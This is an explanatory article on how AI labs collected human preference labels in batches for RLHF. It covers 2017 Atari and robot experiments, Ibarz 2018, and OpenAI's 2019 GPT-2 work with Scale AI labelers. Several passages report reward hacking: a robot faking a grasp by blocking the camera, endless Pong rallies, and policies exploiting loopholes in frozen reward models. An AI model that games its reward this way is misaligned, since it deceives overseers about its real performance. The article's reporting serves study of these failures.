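# Collecting human preference labels in batches as a workflow in AI companies

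## What batch preference labeling is

Batch preference labeling means paying people to judge which of two or more AI outputs is better, and collecting their judgments in large batches before engineers train on them. Each judgment is called a comparison. The people who make comparisons, usually contractors, are called labelers, and a company that recruits and manages them for an AI lab is called a vendor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all trained language models on such labels between 2020 and 2023.

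The labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and people are too slow to grade every output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained each policy on two million outputs, while its largest sets of human labels held about 60,000. RLHF therefore uses a second model, the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give any output a score that predicts human preference. The reward model then grades the policy's outputs in place of the labelers.

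### Why people compare instead of scoring

When labelers score outputs out of ten, one may give a seven where another would give a five for the same quality. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty with scoring text in their early experiments.

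A comparison does lose information, since it records which of two outputs is better but not by how much. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. When Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on true scores and on comparisons, comparisons did much better for simulated robots, while on Atari video games neither was consistently better. That test used error-free, computer-generated judgments, so its results don't reflect human inconsistency, which was the main reason for using comparisons.

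Comparing answers also takes less skill than writing them because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The preferred answer isn't necessarily correct, since labelers only choose the best of the answers shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

Once a labeler has read a long prompt, it makes sense to have them judge several outputs. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs yield 6 and nine yield 36.

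### From comparisons to scores

The reward model takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number. The training data contain no such numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For two outputs A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it gives the probability that a person prefers A:

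P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

If A and B have equal scores, the prediction is that people will prefer A 50% of the time. This rises to about 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, engineers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the labelers' choices. For one comparison it is:

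loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the output the labeler chose, y_l the one the labeler rejected, and σ the Bradley-Terry curve above, σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). If the model scores output A one point above output B, the loss is about 0.31 when the labeler chose A and about 1.31 when the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

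The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by labelers averaged 0.

Using the formula also means assuming that mistakes become ever rarer as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues did not think this was true of tired or careless people, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which limits their predicted probability to 95%. The formula also has only one scale of quality for all labelers. If half of them always prefer short answers and the other half long ones, the best-fitting difference between a short and a long answer is zero, the same as if nobody could tell them apart.

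### From scores to a trained policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy can train against it without labelers. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. Without safeguards, this process tends to go wrong because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and the policy may find outputs that score well but read badly. Over-optimization means continuing to train the policy past the point where the score rises but real quality falls.

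The standard brake is a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the penalized reward as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

R is the policy's reward for output y to prompt x, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model, respectively, give that output, and β sets the size of the penalty for differing from the starting model. If training has made an output ten times as likely as it was in the starting model, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the output loses 0.23 points. An output that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative.

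The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to those for which the reward model's scores are valid, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few answers. Laboratories have disagreed about how large the penalty needs to be. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic set their equivalent of β to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and suspected that they could have done without it. Their tests still showed over-optimization. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models scored the policy similarly up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy's scores were higher on the model it was trained against than on the other.

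### One comparison, from prompt to training run

Ouyang and colleagues include "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" among their sample prompts. Prompts like this come from customers, or labelers write them. The policy then generates two or more answers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's procedure, which draws the two answers from different variants of the model, with different randomness settings, so that labelers see more variety.

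The labeler reads both answers and compares them using the labeling guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as better. The guidelines settle conflicts that would remain if labelers were only asked to pick "the better one". For instance, instructions for making a bomb might be helpful to the person asking but unsafe, so Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The labeler picks the first answer and, under Meta's rules, also marks how much better it is, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

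The company then checks the quality of the labels. Career advice has no answer key, so companies measure the agreement rate, which is how often two people choose the same output in the same comparison. The rate was about 73% among the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A company can also hide benchmark tasks, which have a trusted answer, among the ordinary ones to see who is paying attention.

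The prompt, the answers and the choice go into a database as one record. Engineers fit the reward model to the stored records, then start a training run in which the policy answers prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Ouyang and colleagues set aside 31,000 prompts without human labels for this training run.

| Step | Needs a person? | Needs the policy to be running? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | Usually: a user or a labeler | No |
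| Sampling outputs | No | Yes, to generate |
| Writing the guidelines | Yes, researchers | No |
| Making the comparison | Yes, the labeler | Not for stored outputs; yes in a live chat |
| Checking quality | Yes | No |
| Storing the record | No | No |
| Fitting the reward model | No | No |
| Training the policy | Only if labeling continues during the run | Yes, to generate and to learn |

Preference labels can be collected in batches even when labelers chat with a live model. Anthropic's labelers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, so the model had to be running, but it did not have to be training at the same time. A lab can freeze a copy of the policy, let labelers talk to it for a week, and train afterwards. Most of the human work can therefore happen at a different time and place from the training.

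### Online, offline and batched collection

A team chooses how much time to leave between labeling and training, and this determines how old the labels are when the policy trains on them.

In offline collection, labelers finish before the training run begins, and the reward model stays fixed throughout. Labelers can take weeks, and the company can discard bad labels before they affect training. The weakness is distribution shift, the difference between the outputs that people labeled and those the policy now produces. A reward model trained on clumsy summaries has little relevant data for ranking two polished ones. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without samples from the newest policy.

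Online collection keeps labels current by having people label the policy's latest outputs while it trains and by updating the reward model during the run. But people then have to label fast enough to keep up with training, and the reward model may already have been trained on a careless labeler's choices by the time anyone notices.

Batched collection alternates between labeling and training. Labelers judge a large batch of outputs, then engineers fit a reward model to all the labels gathered so far and train the policy with that reward model held fixed. The improved policy produces the next batch. Ziegler and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as a middle ground between offline and online collection. Each round resembles offline collection, but each new batch of labels covers outputs from the updated policy. A longer round leaves more time for checking but lets the policy drift further from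 the outputs that people have seen.

### The same words with other meanings

Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, and sometimes contradict each other. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week and called this "iterated online" RLHF, though they note that the usage is unconventional because they trained a new model each round. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had earlier followed a similar cycle, alternating large batches of comparisons with retraining, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls this "the offline setting". *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) lists both projects as offline. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "offline" only when a pre-collected dataset is all that is available, and "online" whenever more labels can be gathered adaptively, so weekly batches are online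 by its definition. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) draws a similar line and classifies RLHF as a whole as online.

"Asynchronous" is a worse term because it can also describe online collection. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trained, people compared video clips and the reward model updated in separate processes that "run asynchronously". People were still giving feedback during training, so the collection was online. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in a related sense, to mean that the policy does not have to stop for feedback and the person does not have to be present all the time.

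Recent papers on "asynchronous RLHF" are about scheduling computation, not human labeling. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2025), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues had some processors generate outputs while others trained on slightly older ones, which made training one chatbot about 40% faster. A reward model, rather than human labelers, scored the outputs during these runs. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also use "asynchronous" this way. The word in a title therefore doesn't show when people did the labeling. To find that out, readers have to check whether new human labels arrived while the policy was still changing.

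### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of a human and a machine acting together toward a goal that only the human knows and the machine must learn along the way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it under the name in the paper's title. The human is a second player in the game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with RLHF, which treats people as an outside source of feedback.

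## Atari and simulated robots in 2017, labeled while the agent trained

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their 2017 experiments could count as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. This restriction made the human's part simple enough for contractors, who watched pairs of short video clips and pressed a key to choose the better clip in each. They didn't need to know how the training worked.

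OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the project. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin (2017) in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* that OpenAI had about 55 staff and that he and Paul Christiano made up its safety team. Christiano later told TIME magazine that they began with video games and simulated robots because reinforcement learning worked best there. These tasks also have a true score, which the researchers could hide during training and use afterwards to check what the policy had learned. On Atari, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the points so that the policy couldn't read its reward there.

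### Three processes and a database

In some earlier systems, the policy learned only while a person was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this infeasible for Atari, where a good policy takes thousands of hours of play. They split the work into three processes that ran at the same time:

1. The policy plays and trains on the reward model's scores.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's latest play and sends them to a person, who compares them.
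3. The reward model trains on the comparisons, and the first process receives the updated version.

The reward model was trained on a database of people's judgments. Each record held two clips and a label. Labelers could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". Choosing left or right put all the label's weight on that clip. A tie put half on each, which trained the reward model to give both clips the same score. Pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the database. The reward model scored individual moments of play, and a clip's score was the sum of these scores over its one or two seconds.

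While a contractor thought about an answer, the policy kept training on the current reward model. The new label took effect once the third process used it to update that model. This made the reward change during the run, so the researchers chose learning algorithms that tolerate such changes.

The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels to help choose which pairs of clips people would compare. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. This helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

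Later in 2017 OpenAI released a version of the system for other researchers. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* lists its three main components: a reward model, an example agent and a web app for the labelers. The labeling software was therefore already a separate component, although it still had to run during training.

### What the contractors did

Contractors signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet. During the slot, they opened a web address and compared one pair of clips after another, usually taking three to five seconds per answer. A robot task used 700 human labels, which takes 35 to 60 minutes at that speed. An Atari game used 5,500, or roughly five hours of work. People saw less than 1% of what the policy did.

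The instructions for all the tasks fit on about two pages. The central rule was to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events visible in the clip. A line or two per task explained what counted as good. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. Atari labelers had to play the game for five minutes before labeling, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

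The instructions to labelers set the goal of the training. In the racing game Enduro, the normal goal was to pass as many cars as possible, but a second version of the instructions had labelers prefer staying level with the other cars. The same pair of clips could therefore get opposite labels.

Some goals were easier to judge than to program. The researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. The policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

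Labelers could also misjudge what they saw. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people see depth. On the Atari game Qbert, the policy never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

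### How working hours affected training

Early in a run the reward model needs many labels, since otherwise the policy learns from a nearly random reward. It also needs labels later, because of distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned for a labeling rate that started high and fell. On Atari, labelers began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. From then on the planned rate was roughly proportional to

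5 / (T + 5)

where T is the number of frames of training so far, in millions. The rate falls to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rest followed a similar curve.

The researchers could follow the planned labeling rate exactly with synthetic labels, which a program makes by comparing the true scores of two clips. Contractors worked at uneven rates, so they only approximated it. Because the clips came from recent play, a burst of fast labeling produced many comparisons of similar behavior, and during a gap the policy trained on older judgments. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor deviated from the usual schedule. Each task had only one run with human labels, so this irregularity could not be averaged out across runs.

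The instructions warned contractors that the server might run out of clips, in which case they should wait a minute and refresh the page. If the problem lasted longer, they were to message "@tom" (presumably Tom Brown, a co-author of the paper) on Slack.

On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would still have enough influence as the total grew. In a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 had dropped out by the end. A run took about a day, so nearly half the labels went out of use within about a day of being collected.

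### The price of a run

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, based on renting a machine for $700 a month. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

This estimate covers only the minutes people spent labeling in one successful run. It leaves out recruiting contractors, writing instructions, keeping people available throughout a day of training, and failed runs, which can cost far more. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. The work took eight months instead of the expected three, and the computing cost about $850.

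One mistake in preparing the data delayed Rahtz by a couple of months. The policy and the reward model were trained in separate loops on the same pixel data, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalize it for the reward model. The reward model's accuracy looked fine, so Rahtz had no sign of the cause. Rahtz advises others to avoid papers whose parts have to work together. This is one person's experience, and much of the trouble came from reinforcement learning itself, which would have been just as unreliable with labels from a file. But it shows how hard it can be to find a fault when two models train on each other's results.

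### What happened when all labels came first

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether labeling had to continue during training. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning, trained the reward model on them, and then trained policies without further feedback. The policies performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that could go on forever.

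This probably happened because an untrained Pong policy misses most balls, so early clips would show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained on those clips can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is better than continuing the rally. A policy that returns every ball then gets nearly the best score this reward model can give. In the paper's terms, the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the policy's behavior changed after the labeling ended.

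*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), from DeepMind, describes a related failure. When people stop giving feedback early, the policy goes on to reach situations that no one has labeled, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If it overestimates the reward there, training pushes the policy toward those situations.

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong result that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically." But they only compared labels spread over the whole run with labels made at the start, and didn't test intermediate schedules, such as pausing every few days for a new batch. The result shows that labels have to cover what the policy does later, but it doesn't show that people have to work while the policy trains.

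The test was also a hard case for labels collected early in training, because the policies began with random behavior and ended up doing something completely different. Language models already write competently before RLHF, and a KL penalty keeps them close to their starting point, which helps explain why fixed reward models later worked better for text. Researchers still use fixed datasets even for simulated robots. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained reward models this way on tasks including Reacher and Half Cheetah, partly because it avoided deciding how often to ask for feedback.

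### Synthetic labels and real people

All the labels in the Pong test were synthetic. The program that produced them made no mistakes, so human error can't explain why the early labels failed, and better-trained contractors would not have solved the problem.

The test provides much less evidence about how useful late labels from people are. In the main Atari experiments, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human labels might have been less effective because people made mistakes, contractors labeling the same run disagreed, or their working hours were uneven. They thought a better "pipeline for outsourcing labels" might fix the last two problems, but their experiments did not separate the causes. Human labels sometimes worked better than synthetic ones. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing a car,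 so the policy could learn before it had managed to pass one.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two kinds of labels more carefully. They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, with ten rounds of feedback for each task. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers then divided each policy's performance by that of a policy trained on the true reward.

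After the first round, when the walker's movements were still mostly random, human labels gave better results on all three tasks. For walking, the policy reached 87% with human labels and 69% with synthetic ones. From the last round until the end of training, synthetic labels gave better results on all three. The standing policy averaged 61% with human labels and 96% with synthetic ones over that period, and the gaps for walking and running were smaller. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to guide a policy further once its behavior is close to the target.

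If the same is true of Atari and the 2017 robot tasks, then a test with synthetic labels overstates how much people's late comparisons improve a policy that is already good. It doesn't necessarily overstate their value for catching obvious failures. Anyone watching a Pong rally can tell that it has gone on for ten minutes, but a labeler who sees only two seconds of it might well miss the problem.

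### Training new policies on an old reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether a new policy could train on a finished reward model without waiting for labelers, since the model had already learned from thousands of human judgments. Their paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, was another joint project of DeepMind and OpenAI.

The researchers used nine Atari games and first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. Most runs used synthetic labels, but some used labels from hired contractors. Training consisted of 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, and the reward model stayed fixed during each round. Contractors labeled clips only about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds.

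| | Robots, 2017 | Atari, 2017 | Atari, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels per run | 700 | 5,500 | 6,800 on the full schedule |
| Labels before the main training | About a quarter | 500 | 500 |
| When people labeled | During booked slots | During booked slots | About every six hours |
| Reward model updates | Alongside the policy | Alongside the policy | Between rounds |

Ibarz and colleagues assumed a labeling speed of 750 comparisons an hour. At that rate, the sessions, held every six hours, took about 12 minutes each on average. A full run would have lasted around ten days. Collection was still online, but labelers no longer had to keep pace with the policy minute by minute.

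Human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games, but were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive.

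For the reuse test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original method in any game, even though its reward was good from the first step, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found loopholes in the reward model. This over-optimization persisted only when the feedback had stopped. In ordinary runs, labelers could rate the bad behavior lower once it appeared often enough in the clips.

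In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated why a new policy failed with a reward model that had worked well for the original policy. Using synthetic labels on the Half Cheetah robot, they varied how long the policy trained between sets of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training between sets, the original policy did better, but new policies trained on the finished reward model did worse.

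McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips explain the failures. A policy that improves quickly soon produces mostly good clips, so the labels cover few examples of bad or middling behavior. The original policy no longer needs those examples, but a new policy starts with random movements, for which the reward model had few labels. In a separate test in a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures, since averaging tends to reduce a wrongly high score from one model. McKinney and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger tasks, including the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues used.

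These failures concern old reward models, which keep their loopholes when frozen. Researchers who reuse old comparisons instead can add new ones and fit another reward model. Ibarz and colleagues kept all their comparisons for the length of a run, whereas the 2017 Atari experiments kept at most 3,000. *FLoRA* (2025) proposes a way to adapt an existing reward model to new preferences without losing its performance on the original task. Fitting a new reward model and adapting an old one both still require someone to label what the new policy does.

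## GPT-2 in 2019, with a vendor's labelers inside the training loop

When OpenAI moved from video games to text, its researchers again had people label outputs while the policy trained. Ziegler and colleagues hired Scale AI, a vendor that already handled millions of text and image labeling tasks a day, instead of booking contractors into time slots. The researchers' training program sent questions to Scale's labelers through a software interface.

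The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Two of its four tasks were to continue a short book excerpt, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from a dataset named TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the team had to build significant infrastructure because the work ran alongside GPT-2's development.

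### One question, four answers

Each request to Scale held a prompt and four outputs. A labeler picked the best one, and the interface returned its number. The written instructions were only a few lines per task. For cheerful continuations, labelers had to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately, made sense on its own and added no information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also gave Scale dozens of examples they had labeled themselves, because the instructions did not completely define the tasks.

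The reward model learned from these choices through a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(labeler picks A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

If all four scores are equal, each output has a 25% chance. If A scores one point higher than the other three, which are tied, its chance rises to about 48%.

An earlier version of the project asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, which worked badly in a live system. Labelers adjusted their standards as the policy's outputs changed, so an 8 late in a run didn't mean the same as an 8 at the start. Scores also tended to bunch around a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

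### Keeping labeling and training in step

Ziegler and colleagues decided in advance how many labels they wanted at each point in a run:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/M)²)

Here n counts the outputs the policy has produced in training, and M is the planned total of two million. N₀ is the number of labels due before training starts, and N is the number due by the end. The largest runs used 60,000 labels. If 10,000 of them come before training (a number chosen here for illustration), the schedule looks like this:

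| Outputs so far | Labels due | Labels due per 1,000 further outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 500,000 | 31,875 | 37.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 | 25 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,875 | 12.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

As in 2017, most of the labeling happens early. Offline collection is the special case where N₀ equals N, so no labels are collected during training.

The program paused training whenever it had fewer than l(n) labels. To avoid pauses, it sent Scale another batch of requests whenever the total sent fell below l(n) + 1,000, which kept at least 1,000 queries waiting for labelers. In the example, it would have sent at least 48,500 requests by the halfway point. OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, and at that rate labelers would finish 1,000 queries in only 12 minutes. Slow labeling could now delay the whole run, which it had not done in 2017.

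The researchers trained the reward model once before the policy started and 19 more times during the run, spaced evenly by the number of labels due. In the example, they would retrain it about every 2,500 labels, first after some 51,000 outputs and last after about 1.55 million. The policy would then produce its final 450,000 outputs with a fixed reward model. Each retraining started from the original GPT-2 and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

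Some questions measured progress by showing labelers two outputs from the original GPT-2 and two from the current policy. The answers gave a running estimate of how often people preferred the current policy's outputs. The program also sent 5% of queries to five different labelers to see how often they agreed.

### Minutes instead of days

Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes how this differed from the company's normal service. On most projects, several people worked on each task, one after another or in parallel. This made errors less likely and let Scale estimate each person's accuracy by comparing their answers with the finished version. Scale also held each batch before returning it to the customer, which gave it time to learn more about which labelers were reliable and to have doubtful tasks redone.

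The training runs lasted a few days and needed each answer in under 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives about 30 minutes as the typical delay between generating a sample and getting its label back. This left no time to ask a second labeler or hold batches back. Scale returned each answer as soon as one person had given it, so it had to judge the labelers without having them check each other's work.

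At one point, while waiting for OpenAI to send more tasks, Scale gave its labelers a copy of an old project to keep them "warmed up".

### How often people agreed

Judging labelers was difficult because even careful people often disagreed. On sentiment and Reddit summaries, two of the researchers picked the same output out of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues says that they agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. Their appendix gives those two figures as the agreement between labelers, and has different ones for researchers and labelers:

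| Who was compared, according to the appendix | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The main text's figures probably come from the wrong row. In both versions, the labelers did clearly better than chance but worse than the researchers. The researchers labeled only 100 queries per task, and the appendix gives margins of about five percentage points for every row that involves their labels. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers isn't comparable because those labelers chose between two outputs.

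With agreement this low, it is hard to judge a labeler from a few ordinary tasks. An honest labeler who matched a researcher 40% of the time would get three or fewer matches on ten tasks about 38% of the time, while someone clicking at random would get four or more about 22% of the time. A vendor that required four matches out of ten would therefore dismiss many honest workers and keep many careless ones.

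Ziegler and colleagues thought that asking labelers better questions might help more than collecting extra labels. If one summary is inaccurate and another leaves out the main point, people can reasonably disagree about which is worse. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or suggest a correction. Two labelers might then name different problems but agree that both were real.

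### Benchmark tasks and the longest answer

Scale's solution was to disguise benchmark tasks as ordinary work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) lists hidden questions with known answers as a common method. Scale's in-house quality team usually wrote the benchmark tasks by hand, but OpenAI wanted to start new experiments without waiting for that team. The tasks were also so subjective that it was hard to find examples by hand whose answers were certain.

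Scale therefore built a system that found benchmark tasks automatically:

1. It took a small subset of a new project's tasks.
2. Several of its most trusted labelers did each one.
3. If nearly all of them picked the same output, the task became a benchmark task with that output as its answer.
4. Once there were enough benchmark tasks, Scale opened the project to its wider workforce and mixed them in with the ordinary work.

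This method favors easy tasks, since trusted labelers rarely reach a consensus on ambiguous ones. Scale AI accepted this because it wanted to remove malicious and underqualified people while leaving room for differences in taste. At first it showed benchmark tasks at a fixed rate, so it was slow to notice when a good labeler had a bad day. It then began sending a labeler more benchmark tasks as soon as it suspected a drop in quality.

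The benchmark tasks failed on the project for descriptive continuations. An audit found that quality had fallen, and labelers were also spending less time on each task. The most descriptive of the four continuations was usually the longest, so labelers could pass by picking the longest option without reading any of them, which paid much better than doing the work honestly. Scale fixed the problem by adding benchmark tasks in which the longest option was wrong and giving them extra weight. Looking for consensus among trusted labelers may have contributed to the problem, since they would agree most readily when one continuation had far more detail than the others.

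Alongside the benchmark tasks, Scale set up alerts for unusual changes in agreement, speed or time per task. Its quality team reviewed labelers close to the cutoff to see whether the system was removing good people or keeping bad ones. Every day, labelers also redid a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had labeled, and the system raised an alert if their answers were worse than expected.

Later research supports the two properties Scale was aiming for. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues modeled a company that pays a bonus to labelers who pass a hidden test. They concluded that the test questions should have highly certain answers and a similar format to normal questions. In experiments with paid participants, such questions revealed people's behavior better than a standard survey check that tells people which answer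 to give.

Scale's consensus method provided certainty about the benchmark answers, but keeping benchmark and ordinary tasks similar was harder during a live run. The benchmark tasks used outputs from the original GPT-2, while the ordinary tasks used outputs from a policy that kept changing. Ziegler and colleagues report that the two became distinguishable during training. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collaborate to identify benchmark questions and reserve their effort for them. Nobody reported that Scale's labelers did this, but it became easier to do as the policy improved.

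Quality control also made each usable label more expensive. Scale paid people to answer benchmark tasks and threw away the work of those who failed. The label counts that Ziegler and colleagues report leave out both the benchmark answers and the discarded work. These extra answers could easily outnumber the labels OpenAI used in a short run, but they were a modest addition in the longer runs.

### Did fresh labels make better models?

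Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies with online labels and others with offline labels. In the offline runs, people labeled only outputs of the original GPT-2. The researchers then asked Scale's labelers which policy's outputs they preferred, using 1,024 prompts per comparison and three labelers per prompt.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Prompts on which the online policy won |
|---|---|---|
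| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% (the paper's introduction says 71%) |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

For the style tasks, labeling during the run brought no clear benefit. These tasks needed few labels, and policies trained with 20,000 offline labels did hardly better than those trained with 5,000. The researchers suggest that models like GPT-2 can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. If so, a reward model could recognize cheerful text without training on the policy's latest output. Human labels were still useful, as a policy trained with 5,000 of them beat one trained with an automatic classifier of product reviews in 77% of cases.

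For summaries, the online policy clearly won by either figure, and the researchers noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. They also computed ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The online policy averaged 28.7 across three versions of ROUGE on news, compared with 25.6 for the offline policy, but the two were almost equal on Reddit, at 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the gap may be "largely noise", because results varied a lot between runs and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

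Other results from the same experiments show how large the noise could be. On Reddit, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. On news, the 60,000-label policy beat the 15,000-label one only 47% of the time. The extra labels probably didn't make the policies worse, so win rates might vary by ten percentage points or more between runs. Online collection's win rate of about 65% on both summary tasks is still decent evidence in its favor, but it can't show how large the advantage is.

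The comparison was also unfair to offline collection in one respect. Ziegler and colleagues had expected online labeling to be crucial, so they collected even the offline labels under the same tight deadlines. The offline policies therefore had the disadvantage of older labels without the main benefit of offline collection, which is time to check the labels.

### The models learned to copy

Labelers preferred GPT-2's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers disagreed and thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

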